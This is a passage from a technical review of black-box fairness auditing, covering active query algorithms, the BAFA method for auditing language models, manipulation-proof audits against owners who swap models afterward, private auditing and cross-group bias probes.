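In step 3, the algorithm gives every applicant a small weight and a random threshold. When an extreme model disagrees with the proposed one on some applicants, the algorithm doubles those applicants' weights until they add up to more than 1. It then adds the applicants whose weights have reached their thresholds to the list. Applicants who would help rule out many extreme models are therefore soon listed.

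The lender with a threshold of 21 shows how a wrong proposal still helps. With ε = 0.05, an audit could go like this:

| Proposed threshold | List of scores | Gaps of models that agree with the proposal | Lender's answers | Thresholds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 25 and 35 | 0.25 to 0.34 | approves both | 1 to 25 |
| 13 | 7 and 17 | 0.07 to 0.16 | refuses both | 18 to 25 |
| 21 | 17 and 25 | 0.17 to 0.24 | refuses 17, approves 25 | 18 to 25 |

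A threshold of 31 would have refused a score of 25, so the first list disproves the first proposal. The second list disproves the second proposal. The auditor already has both answers for the third list, so the audit ends after four queries with a reported gap of 0.205. The true gap is 0.20, and eight thresholds are still possible.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of queries is at most of order

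Cost(H) · M · log(|H|·M/δ) · log|X|

where |X| is the number of different applicants. The algorithm therefore exceeds the optimum only by logarithmic factors, but these can be large. For 1,000 models, 10,000 applicants, M = 10 and δ = 0.05, they multiply to about 1,100, before constant factors. An auditor could rule out 1,000 models one at a time with at most 999 queries. So the bound shows that the algorithm scales well to very large classes, but it is no help in planning a small audit.

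### Tests on small datasets

Yan and Zhang tested the algorithm on logistic regressions trained on two datasets, the COMPAS records and a set of students' school results. They compared it with CAL and random querying at budgets of 20 to 120 queries, and repeated each audit 50 times. Their algorithm left the smallest μ-diameter at every budget on both datasets. CAL usually did at least as well as random querying.

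The results for accuracy were less clear. One of the two active methods usually beat random queries, but neither was consistently better than the other. For each method, including random queries, the researchers drew 500 models at random from the final version space and averaged the errors of their gaps. They didn't estimate the gap from the random queries by simply counting approvals, so the experiment compares ways of shrinking a version space and doesn't show whether any of them beats direct estimation.

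Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) reimplemented the algorithm in *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*, with less favourable results. In tests on the records of 6,172 COMPAS defendants, with two kinds of model and up to 600 queries, the algorithm was never substantially better than random querying, so they questioned whether its complexity is worthwhile.

They also tried a version that keeps a model in the version space if it contradicts at most a few answers. An auditor may need this allowance if the class isn't quite right. For decision trees, the relaxed version reached a μ-diameter of 0.25 after about 200 queries, compared with about 600 for random queries. For linear classifiers, it was slightly slower than random queries at first, and after 200 queries all the methods performed equally well.

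These results are preliminary, and the test differs from the original one. Godinot and colleagues queried one applicant from each list before building a new list, and they allowed five contradictions when measuring every method's μ-diameter. A μ-diameter of 0.25 is also modest, because it fixes the gap only to within 0.125. By the normal approximation, 200 random queries split equally between two groups estimate the gap directly to within about 0.14 at 95% confidence. However, the direct estimate gives no information about other models that fit the same answers.

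### Adapting the method to language models

The Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA) of Hartmann and colleagues applies the same idea to language models that return scores. It uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well a model ranks cases in each of two groups. For a hate-speech detector, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two hateful comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the hateful comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The audited property, ΔAUC, is the AUC for one group minus the AUC for the other. To calculate it, the auditor needs the model's scores and must know which comments are actually hateful.

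The audit begins with one text from each combination of group and correct label. Each round then has four steps:

1. The auditor trains a BERT surrogate to make ΔAUC as large as possible while staying within a tolerance λ of every score received so far. In the main experiments, λ was 0.01.
2. It trains another surrogate to make ΔAUC as small as possible under the same constraint.
3. The two values form an interval, and the auditor takes the midpoint as its estimate. If half the width of the interval is at most ε, it can stop.
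4. Otherwise, it looks for the texts on which the two surrogates' scores differ most, and queries the audited model on the top 16.

AUC depends only on whether each pair of scores is in the right order, so small changes to a surrogate often leave it unchanged, and gradient-based training can't improve it directly. Hartmann and colleagues replace each yes/no comparison with a smooth function of the difference between the two scores. To enforce the tolerance, they penalize each score that the surrogate fails to match and increase the penalty for as long as the mismatch lasts. They also adjust the ranking in step 4 so that the queried texts don't come mostly from one group or label.

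The tolerance explains why disagreement is a useful guide. If one surrogate scores a comment 0.8 and the other scores it 0.3, no answer is within 0.01 of both, so the query must rule out at least one of them. The same holds whenever their scores differ by more than 2λ. However, another surrogate with almost the same ΔAUC may replace the one ruled out, so the interval may not narrow much.

BAFA can therefore work before any surrogate is a faithful copy of the audited model. For the hate-speech detector, a faithful copy took about 500 to 750 queries. BAFA needs its two surrogates to match only the scores the auditor has received, and uses their other predictions to choose the next query. If those predictions are poor, the auditor may waste some queries, but the auditor doesn't treat the predictions as the audited model's answers. Yan and Zhang's algorithm depends more on its proposed model,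 because it builds a whole list around that model's decisions before making a query.

### What BAFA saved in two audits

In the first case study, Hartmann and colleagues built a biased system by training a hate-speech detector on data in which they had flipped many of the labels for comments about marginalised groups. On about 50,000 comments from CivilComments, a collection of comments on news sites, the detector's true ΔAUC was about 0.14.

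The second audit tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 50,000 short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The model estimated how likely each person was to be a professor, and the audit compared its rankings for men and women. Nobody had planted a bias, and the true difference was only about 0.02 to 0.045.

The comparison method was stratified sampling, which picks texts at random but keeps the groups in proportion. The researchers also tested a version of BAFA that trains the two extreme surrogates but picks its queries by stratified sampling. The table gives the number of queries after which the average error over 20 runs first fell below the target:

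| Audit | Target error | BAFA | BAFA without active selection | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| CivilComments | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

For a target of 0.02, BAFA needed about 41 times fewer queries on CivilComments and five times fewer on Bias in Bios. Most of this reduction came from the surrogates, as the middle column shows. On CivilComments, using them to estimate ΔAUC from an ordinary stratified sample cut the number of queries by a factor of 13, and choosing queries by disagreement cut it by another factor of three.

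The savings were much smaller for a target of 0.05. On Bias in Bios, that target is too loose to be informative, because an auditor who made no queries and reported a difference of zero would also have met it.

The average errors at fixed budgets give a fuller picture:

| Queries | CivilComments, BAFA | CivilComments, stratified | Bias in Bios, BAFA | Bias in Bios, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
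| 100 | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| 250 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.025 |

On Bias in Bios, BAFA did worse than stratified sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. Hartmann and colleagues think this is probably because BERT is so different from GPT-4.1-mini. BAFA later pulled ahead, but its lead had shrunk to 0.007 by 1,000 queries.

More elaborate choices didn't help much. The researchers added Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier rounds to predict which texts will narrow the interval most. They expected it to beat simple disagreement, but for a target of 0.02 it needed 256 queries on CivilComments and 356 on Bias in Bios. Replacing BERT as the surrogate with a smaller or slightly larger related model made little difference to the final error, though they ran each surrogate only three times.

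### When a real auditor could stop

The query counts show when the estimate became accurate, but an auditor who doesn't know the true ΔAUC can't tell when that happens. The auditor has to use the width of the interval to decide when to stop, and the interval can stay wide long after its midpoint is accurate. Hartmann and colleagues didn't use this stopping rule in their case studies. In tuning runs with the same settings as the CivilComments audit, the final interval was 0.183 wide on average, or about ±0.09, so an auditor waiting for a guarantee of ±0.02 would usually have had to continue querying.

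The interval's width was still informative on CivilComments, where its correlation with the actual error was 0.74. For GPT-4.1-mini the correlation was only 0.44, and the interval usually missed the true difference. So in the GPT-4.1-mini audit, which most resembled a real one, the auditor could not rely on either the width or the interval to decide when to stop.

The counts are also uncertain. On CivilComments, the average error first fell below 0.02 after 144 queries but was still 0.020 after 250, so it didn't improve steadily after the first crossing. The 95% confidence interval for the number of queries stratified sampling needed ran from 1,268 to 7,652, so the saving could be much smaller or larger than 41-fold. On Bias in Bios, the interval was 564 to 3,060.

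Neither method had a worst-case guarantee at these budgets. Hartmann and colleagues' general bound for random sampling requires about 175,000 queries to estimate ΔAUC to within 0.02 at 95% confidence, more than three times the number of comments in the pool. The 5,956 queries in the table were enough on average because real scores are far from the worst case that the bound covers.

BAFA replaces queries with computation. The researchers used 828 hours of GPU time for 196 runs, and training the two extreme surrogates took 60% to 70% of the time in a typical run. Each query required about 40 seconds of computation on CivilComments and 17 seconds on Bias in Bios. At those rates, reaching an average error of 0.02 took roughly 1.6 hours in either audit. BAFA therefore used about one second of GPU time for each query it saved on CivilComments, and four seconds on Bias in Bios.

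If a GPU costs $2 an hour, four seconds cost about a fifth of a cent, so BAFA would save money on Bias in Bios only if each query cost more than that. BAFA makes more sense when a service limits the number of queries or when each query discloses personal data. Hartmann and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by retraining the extreme surrogates less often and starting from the previous round's versions, but they haven't measured how many extra queries this would take.

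## Findings that must hold if the model changes after the audit

An audit measures the model that answered the queries. If the lender replaces that model a month later, the reported gap may be wrong for the new one. The lender may simply have retrained its model on recent repayment data, or it may have shown the auditor one model and then switched to a more profitable one. Yan and Zhang define a stricter kind of audit for both cases. An audit that makes queries S and reports the estimate μ̂ is ε-manipulation-proof if

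|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h in V(S)

The lender may switch to any model in the version space V(S), and the estimate must still be within ε of the new model's gap.

A μ-diameter of at most 2ε is enough, because the midpoint of the surviving models' gaps is then within ε of each of them. In the earlier example with 101 possible score thresholds, four queries left thresholds 21 to 26, with gaps from 0.20 to 0.25. An auditor who reports 0.225 is off by at most 0.025, even if the lender later raises its threshold from 21 to 26. If the lender raises it to 30, it has to refuse a score of 26, which it approved during the audit, so the auditor can detect the change by repeating that query.

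The guarantee therefore holds only while the audited answers stay the same, and ordinary retraining will usually change some of them. A change to any one of them voids the guarantee, even if the gap stays the same. If an update changes a random 2% of decisions, the chance that none of 500 audited answers changes is about 1 in 24,000.

The new model must also belong to the auditor's hypothesis class. The lender in the earlier fraud example kept all seven audited answers but refused applicants with scores above 90, which reduced the gap from 0.20 to 0.10. The guarantee also assumes that the applicants stay the same, because the gap can change when different people apply, even if the model doesn't.

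### Why an accurate sample doesn't limit later changes

Yan and Zhang use an example to show how many queries the stricter guarantee can require. A lender always refuses one group. The other group contains n different applicants, all equally common, and the lender may approve any subset of them. The auditor wants to estimate the gap in approval rates between the groups to within 0.25.

| Applicants in the second group | Random queries to estimate today's gap (95% confidence) | Queries for a guarantee against later changes |
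|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 500,000 |

The estimate takes a constant number of queries, but the guarantee takes a number proportional to n. After 30 queries in a group of 1,000, the lender can still change the other 970 decisions without contradicting the audit. The range of possible gaps shrinks to 0.50 only after 500 queries, when its midpoint is within 0.25 of every possible gap.

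Random sampling works for measuring today's gap because the lender made its decisions before it knew whom the auditor would pick. After the audit, the lender knows who was picked and can treat everyone else differently.

A deterministic method's queries are predictable even during the audit. As the earlier fixed-list example showed, such a method needs more than n/2 queries to estimate today's gap with an error below 0.25.

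### Models that can fit any set of answers

In 2024, Godinot and colleagues extended this reasoning to both groups. Let s₀ and s₁ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. If the hypothesis class contains every possible way of approving and refusing the applicants, then

diam_μ(V(S)) = 2 − (s₀ + s₁)

In each group, the lender could later approve or refuse everyone outside the audit, so the approval rate can vary over a range of 1 minus the audited share. The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates, so its range is the sum of their ranges. An auditor who has queried 10% of each group still has a μ-diameter of 1.8, out of a possible 2. To guarantee the gap to within ±0.05, the auditor would have to query 95% of each group.

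The formula doesn't depend on the answers or on which members of each group the auditor queries. Each answer settles one decision and leaves all the others open, because the class contains a model for every combination of decisions. A carefully chosen applicant therefore reduces the μ-diameter by exactly as much as a random one from the same group. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know the hypothesis class, since they can't rule out any combination.

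The auditor's only useful choice is how many people to query from each group. With 900 applicants in one group and 100 in the other, querying everyone in the smaller group reduces the μ-diameter to 1, whereas using the same 100 queries on 10% of each group leaves it at 1.8. But an auditor who queries only the smaller group learns nothing about approvals in the larger one.

Choosing well which applicants to query can help when the model's capacity is limited. Godinot and colleagues analyse a "dictionary" model, which approves a list of at most m people and refuses everyone else. If m is 50 and each group has 500 members, the gap can range from −0.10 to 0.10. Once the auditor has found 30 people on the list, the lender has only 20 approvals left to assign, and the μ-diameter falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Finding 30 refusals instead wouldn't have reduced it at all. If the list has room for everyone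 the auditor hasn't queried, the formula for unrestricted models applies again.

Real models can't fit every possible labelling of a large population, but some can match any moderate number of chosen answers and still follow a useful rule elsewhere. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Suppose a class can do this for the audited 10% of two equally large groups, and can also tell the groups apart with 5% error among everyone else. The model that favours one group most can then reach a gap at least 1.62 away from that of the model that favours the other group most. Even the best choice of queries could therefore reduce the μ-diameter by at most 0.18 compared with the unrestricted case. (The general bound that Godinot and colleagues publish for benign overfitting is zero or negative when the auditor queries equal shares of both groups, so it doesn't establish this.)

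### Tests on trees, boosted trees and linear models

Godinot and colleagues measured how much four kinds of model could change after an audit: linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They tried 500 combinations of settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and treated each as a separate hypothesis class. For each class, they audited a random 10% of a dataset and averaged the μ-diameter over 15 audits.

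On the larger datasets, 22,268 records of adults' incomes and 6,172 COMPAS records, linear models and perceptrons had very low μ-diameters at every setting. Trees and boosted trees could be much harder to audit, with some settings coming close to the theoretical maximum on the income data. The same happened on a set of 395 student records, where even the simpler models could fit enough of the data to leave a wide range of gaps.

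The researchers also measured each model class's capacity by how well its best model could fit records with random labels, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect fit). The μ-diameter rose with capacity on all three datasets. On COMPAS, no class scored above 0.2, and the μ-diameters were also smaller. An auditor who knows the model class can run this test before making any queries.

### How far the gap can rise after a fixed number of queries

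Verma and colleagues calculated how much an unrestricted lender can increase the gap after an audit of B records. Let N be the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the lender reversed them: refusals in the group with the higher approval rate and approvals in the other. Let s_max be the size of the larger group. The lender can then increase the gap by at least

(N − B) / s_max

or by zero, if B is larger than N.

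For example, suppose a lender approves half the people in each of two groups of 500, so the gap in approval rates is 0. The lender could widen the gap by approving the 250 people it refused in the first group and refusing the 250 it approved in the second, so N is 500. If the auditor has queried 100 of these 500 people, 50 from each group, the lender can still reverse the other 400 decisions. That would raise the first group's approval rate to 90%, lower the second's to 10%, and widen the gap to 0.8.

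This calculation is generous to the auditor because it assumes the auditor knows, before querying anyone, which people the lender has approved and which group the lender will later favour. If the lender favoured the second group instead, none of the 100 queries would constrain it, and the gap could reach 1. If the auditor queries 50 random applicants from each group, the lender can reach a gap of 0.9 in either direction, which agrees with the μ-diameter of 1.8 above. Verma and colleagues describe their bound as tight for equal groups, but this is true only if the lender can't reverse the direction of the gap.

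The audit set that best prevents one kind of change is unrepresentative. It contains 50 applicants the lender refused from one group and 50 it approved from the other, so its gap is 1 when the true gap is 0. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider audits in which the sample's gap must be close to the true one. If the sample has equal numbers from each group and its gap exactly matches the true one, their bound for the same case is 0.9. To limit the possible increase to 0.10 with such a sample, the auditor would need to query 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

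They also searched for the most biased logistic regressions and small neural networks that still matched the audited answers. The increases in bias they found were consistently below the theoretical bounds. On the COMPAS data, a logistic regression could become only slightly more biased after about 50 queries. On the student data, auditing records near the model's decision boundary limited later changes more than auditing randomly selected records, especially for the neural networks.

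### How realistic the worst case is

In the example with 1,000 applicants, a lender that raises the gap from 0 to 0.8 has to reverse 400 decisions. If its original model was right about 80% of applicants, including 80% of those 400, its accuracy would fall to 56%, which few lenders would accept.

Smaller changes to the gap reduce accuracy much less. To raise the gap by 0.10, which could easily matter to a regulator, the lender needs to reverse only 50 decisions, and it can pick borderline cases. If the original model was correct on 60% of them, the new one is correct on 40%, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79%.

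The need for accuracy can also work against the auditor. If the lender gave up some accuracy to reduce its gap before the audit, it would regain that accuracy afterward by going back to the old model. So owners' need for accuracy mainly rules out extreme gaps.

In experiments by Godinot and colleagues, the settings that predicted new cases best on the income and COMPAS data had low capacity and μ-diameters near zero, so an owner who simply wants the best model will probably choose one that is easy to audit. But within each family of models, choosing the hardest setting to audit usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exceptions were trees and linear models on the small student dataset.

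That comparison uses the most accurate model at each setting. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the model the lender would switch to, which matches the audited answers but has a very different gap. For linear models on the two larger datasets, the small loss of accuracy is also not very worrying, since even the hardest setting left little room for change.

There is some evidence that companies react to scrutiny. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which left other scam advertisements in place. Much like the lender in these examples, Meta reacted to known queries, although it removed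 advertisements rather than replacing a model.

### Agreeing on which updates to allow

A lender that retrains its model for good reasons needs a rule that lets some audited answers change. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, the owner tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to, for example random forests. The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor receives the current model's decisions on a random sample of applicants and estimates the gap.
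2. It calculates the gap for models in the declared class.
3. It identifies those whose gap is within ε of the current one. These form the "prospect class", the updates that preserve the audited property.

The auditor has to find only one such model in a weak audit, but all of them in a strong audit. A new model may treat many individual applicants differently as long as the gap between the groups stays the same.

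The paper criticises manipulation-proof audits for leaving the model essentially unchanged. This criticism holds if the auditor reconstructs the model almost completely. It applies less if the auditor stops as soon as the μ-diameter is small. In the example above, six thresholds were still possible after four queries.

Ajarra and Basu introduce the statistical parity (SP) dimension to measure how hard these audits are. Like the VC dimension, it counts the ways in which a class can label a set of applicants, but it treats labelings as the same if they produce the same gap between the two groups' acceptance rates. For example, linear classifiers with two features can label two men and one woman in all eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The VC dimension is log₂8 = 3, while the SP dimension is log₂5, or about 2.3.

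For larger sets of applicants, the two measures are almost the same. With ten people from each group, the paper's formula reduces 20 only to about 19.997. The required sample size grows with the SP dimension divided by ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, so the new measure makes little practical difference to it. A class with an infinite VC dimension isn't auditable in this sense.

For a declared class of 1,000 models and ε = δ = 0.05, the paper's bound for finite classes gives a sample size of about 86,000 applicants. But the auditor needs the lender's answers only to estimate the current model's gap, and 2,952 queries are enough for that. The auditor can run the candidate models itself, on records that the lender never sees.

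In tests with 1,000 samples, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with neural networks and random forests. They write that the error in the gap stayed below their tolerance of 0.005, but their summary of the results lists errors of 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data, which are still small enough for many audits.

This approach depends on the lender using a model from the approved set. An auditor who can only send queries can't easily confirm that, so the agreement allows legitimate updates but doesn't prevent the lender from switching to a model outside the set.

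### Keeping the auditor's data private

An auditor can also use information that the lender doesn't have. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study owners who give the auditor different answers from those their customers get. They call the set of models that an auditor could reasonably expect the "auditor prior". They prove that a prior known to the owner gives no protection if it includes at least one fair model, because the owner can answer as that model would. An auditor therefore can't rely on a public dataset or on a hypothesis class that the owner has declared.

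One proposal is for the auditor to privately collect records with known correct answers. If the lender's answers are wrong on too many of these records, the auditor concludes that the lender has altered them. Suppose that, in the auditor's records, 70% of one group and 50% of an equally large group repaid their loans. A lender that shows the auditor equal approval rates must be wrong about at least 10% of these people. That error rate is suspicious if unaltered models are nearly always right, but not if they are typically wrong about 20% of people. If both groups repaid at the same rate, the lender could show equal approval rates without making any errors, so the test couldn't detect this kind of manipulation.

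The experiments confirmed that the difficulty of the task matters. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used US employment records and photographs of celebrities, and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples. When the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling, which models do well, the gap that an owner could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor's dataset grew. In the other three cases they show, an owner could hide some of the gap even when the auditor had the largest dataset.

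This method tests the answers an owner gives during the audit, so it doesn't restrict what the owner does afterwards. For that, the auditor can hide which records it has audited. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a way to do this:

1. The two sides agree on a large set of candidate records. The owner labels all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the labels during the audit.
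2. The auditor reads the answers for a random subset through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones.
3. The auditor calculates the gap from those answers.

In an ordinary audit of 400 people, half from each group, a model's owner can hide 0.01 of the gap between the groups by changing two answers. An owner who doesn't know which records count has to change answers throughout the candidate set, which is easier to detect. The researchers calculated the chance of detection for an auditor who already knows the true answers to some of the audited records. For COMPAS, with groups defined by race and 50 such records, the owner's not knowing which records count raised the chance of detecting that half the gap was hidden from 68% to 90%. With five records, the chance rose from 11% to 21%. On a hate speech dataset in which the smaller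 group made up 8% of the records, it stayed below 3% even with 50.

Hiding the list of queried applicants from the lender would also help against changes after the audit. In the earlier example, the auditor has queried 100 of 1,000 applicants, who form two equal groups. To raise the gap by 0.10, the lender must reverse at least 50 of the 1,000 decisions. If it doesn't know which applicants were queried, the chance that it misses all of them is less than 1%, so the auditor would almost certainly notice the change by repeating its queries. The auditor would have to hide the repeated queries too, or the lender would learn the list from them.

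### Auditing again

The simplest response is to repeat the direct estimate periodically. Suppose there are 100,000 applicants and a model that can fit any answers. Guaranteeing an estimate to within ±0.05 despite later changes would take 95,000 queries. Monthly audits would take 4,940 queries each, or 59,280 a year, for all twelve estimates to be within 0.05 with 95% confidence. These audits cover any new model, even if it contradicts earlier answers or doesn't belong to a known class.

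Repeated audits don't show what the lender did between them, and they fail if the lender recognises the queries and answers them differently. Each audit also takes staff time. According to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, a comprehensive audit in a regulated setting can take several months. Verma and colleagues leave repeated audits to future work, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for continuous auditing methods.

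The auditor can save queries by first checking whether the model has changed. Suppose the auditor repeats 146 randomly chosen queries from each group and every answer is the same as before. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the lender has changed at most 2.5% of decisions in either group, so the gap has moved by at most 0.05. This takes 292 queries, about a tenth of the number needed for a new estimate. The check works for ordinary retraining, which doesn't treat the audited applicants specially. A lender that knows which applicants were audited could keep their answers fixed and change the rest.

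Researchers have also developed "fingerprints", small sets of queries whose answers help distinguish one model from another. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's draft doctoral thesis, introduces a simple baseline fingerprint for detecting changes after an audit and finds that most published methods do no better. A fingerprint can reveal that the lender has replaced its model, but the auditor still has to measure the new model's gap.

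## What a reconstructing audit discloses, and audits that disclose less

A more faithful surrogate gives the auditor more of the lender's model. Anyone who obtains a perfect copy can offer the same service, or search it for the easiest way to turn a refusal into an approval. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* also lists privacy as a risk, because attackers can use a copy to infer sensitive data. The lender must therefore trust the auditor's discretion and computer security.

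Ajarra and Basu propose a measure of what an audit gives away, which they call identity leakage:

leakage = log₂(|H| / |V|)

Here |H| and |V| are the sizes of the hypothesis class and the version space. Each bit of leakage halves the number of candidates. In the earlier example with 101 possible thresholds, identifying the threshold leaks 6.7 bits. An auditor who stops after four queries, knowing the gap to within 0.05, has still learned 4.1 bits.

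An auditor that uses direct estimation builds no copy of the model, but its record of answers could be used to train one. In the threshold example, a sample of 2,952 random applicants would almost certainly include people with scores of 20 and 21, and the decisions at those two scores reveal the threshold. The amount disclosed depends on the answers the lender gives, whatever the auditor plans to do with them.

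### What contracts forbid and what regulators can demand

Some providers forbid reconstruction in their contracts. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, for example, banned attempts to reverse-engineer its models or discover their underlying components, except where the law overrides such a ban. These bans matter most to journalists and researchers who audit through an ordinary account, since a regulator can rely on its legal powers instead.

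Those powers have limits too. Cen and Alur point out that the risk assessment section of the California Consumer Privacy Act doesn't require a business to disclose trade secrets, and that regulators enforcing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may demand only what is necessary and proportionate.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets conditions for each level of access. For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data, where appropriate through an API. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and audits based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 78 obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.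 For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the European Commission request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission can use this power from August 2026.

The Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines, so it wouldn't help with a lender. Under Article 40, regulators can require these companies to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to the algorithms themselves. Under either law, an authority that can't settle a question by testing can seek access to the system instead of rebuilding it from queries.

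### Asking only for differences between groups

Ajarra and Basu try to limit disclosure by changing what a query returns. In a cross-group query, the auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the differences between their decisions. With two groups, the response is h(x₁) − h(x₂), where h is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. They use the term "bias probe" for the function that gives this response for every pair.

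Suppose the lender approves 80% of men and 60% of women, and the auditor pairs them at random:

| Man | Woman | Response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved | refused | 1 | 32% |
| refused | approved | −1 | 12% |
| approved | approved | 0 | 48% |
| refused | refused | 0 | 8% |

The average response is 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20, which is the demographic parity gap. Ajarra and Basu prove that this equality holds however the auditor forms the pairs, as long as the men and the women in them are each representative of their group. An auditor who averages the responses for 1,476 random pairs therefore gets the same direct estimate, with the same guarantee, as one who sees all 2,952 decisions.

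But a response still contains about 80% of the information in the two separate decisions, measured in bits. A response of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, and only a 0 leaves doubt about them. In the table, 44% of the pairs give a 1 or −1.

More groups make the disclosure worse. If a query includes one person from each of four groups, the differences reveal all four decisions unless the lender approves all four people or rejects all four. With approval rates of 50%, the decisions remain uncertain in only one query in eight.

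An auditor that can choose the pairs freely can get around the restriction entirely. Once a response of 1 has shown that a man was approved, the auditor can pair him with any woman to learn whether she was approved. The full set of differences determines every individual decision unless the lender approves everyone or refuses everyone. Ajarra and Basu therefore require the auditor to fix how it forms pairs before the first query. After that, it can skip pairs but can't design new ones.

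### How k-ALeBi learns a probe

The k-ALeBi algorithm works like CAL, but on pairs of people (or sets of k people, for k groups). It starts with a class of possible probes, such as all those that linear classifiers can produce, and draws pairs at random. It submits only the pairs on which the remaining probes disagree, then computes the gap from any probe that fits all the responses.

The auditor can also average the learned probe's responses for people with particular incomes or ages to see where the gap arises. On the COMPAS data, Ajarra and Basu found larger estimated gaps among non-white defendants with several earlier arrests. They caution that such patterns don't show that a feature causes the gap.

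The number of queries depends on the inter-group star number, s. This is the largest number of pairs for which the class contains a probe and a separate rival for each pair, where each rival differs from the probe on its own pair and on none of the others. To confirm the probe, the auditor has to check all these pairs, because each response rules out only one rival. Hira and colleagues' lender, who approves everyone while each rival model refuses one person, is the same situation with single applicants instead of pairs.

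The bounds also use the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, D, which extends the VC dimension to functions with more than two possible values. To learn a probe that is wrong on at most a share ε of pairs, k-ALeBi draws about

n = (D + ln(4/δ)) / ε

pairs. It submits at most on the order of s·log(n/s) + log(1/δ) of them, and never more than n. No method can do with fewer than order max(D, min(s, 1/ε)) queries in the worst case.

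A wrong response is off by at most 2, so setting ε = 0.025 keeps the error in the gap within 0.05. With s = D = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give 296 pairs and at most 34 queries, ignoring constant factors in n, whereas the direct estimate takes 1,476 pairs. As with reconstruction, the saving depends on choosing the right class.

Ajarra and Basu also state that an auditor can learn a probe only if s is finite. This contradicts their upper bound, because n queries are enough whenever D is finite. A large s means only that the number of queries may grow with 1/ε instead of log(1/ε).

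### Whether the probes protect the model

Ajarra and Basu give an example in which probes are supposed to be easier to learn than models. The models are linear classifiers with two features and a boundary through the origin. Each person in one group has a partner in the other with the same features rotated by 90 degrees. Ajarra and Basu calculate a star number of 3 for the probes and take the classifiers' star number to be infinite.

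The star number for lines through the origin is 2, because each decision limits the boundary's direction to half a circle, and only the tightest limit on each side matters. (It is infinite for lines that don't have to pass through the origin.) By this measure, the probes in this example are therefore no easier to learn. They also don't protect the model, because every classifier produces a different probe, so an auditor who has learned the probe can work out the classifier.

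A simpler case does support the general idea. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender's model ignores gender, and pairs each woman with a man whose application is otherwise identical. The model must treat both the same, so every response is 0 and the auditor needs no queries, although reconstructing the model might take thousands. Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that their own result depends on restricting the pairs.

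They also prove that extracting a model through cross-group queries is computationally hard. Given a list of candidate models, a list of permitted queries and a limit B, it is NP-complete to decide whether at most B of the queries can distinguish every candidate from the others. They prove this by a reduction from Minimum Test Cover, which asks for the fewest tests that distinguish every pair of items on a list.

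The difficulty of finding the smallest set of queries offers the lender little protection, because an attacker doesn't need the smallest set. Repeatedly choosing the query that separates the most remaining pairs of models gives a set larger only by a logarithmic factor. Finding the smallest set is also just as hard with ordinary queries. In the proof, one person in each queried pair is always approved, so the response reveals the other person's decision, as an ordinary query would.

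### Comparing k-ALeBi with the two basic routes

Ajarra and Basu tested k-ALeBi against their own versions of the two routes, ReconAudit and DirectAudit. They audited linear models, random forests and neural networks trained on the COMPAS, German Credit and student datasets, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. After 1,000 queries, k-ALeBi generally had a much smaller error than either baseline. However, ReconAudit's error could fall to almost zero when its finite list of candidates included the audited model and the queries identified it. An auditor of a real lender would rarely have such a list.

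They also compared k-ALeBi with Yan and Zhang's algorithm on linear models with two groups. On COMPAS, the errors were 0.00002 and 0.00005. Changing one person's decision in that dataset would move the gap by more than either error, so the difference between them has no practical importance.

Ajarra and Basu report much lower leakage for k-ALeBi than for ReconAudit, but they measure it by counting the individual decisions revealed. They argue that cross-group queries don't reveal these decisions directly, but a response of 1 or −1 reveals two of them. Their appendix allows for up to two revealed decisions per query when there are two groups, so the size of k-ALeBi's advantage depends on which count one uses.

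In another experiment, the owner falsified answers to hide the gap. Robust k-ALeBi handles this by replacing each query with many queries about similar pairs and using the most common response. On a linear model trained on the COMPAS data, Ajarra and Basu let the owner attack each response with a probability of 40%, and averaged the results over five runs:

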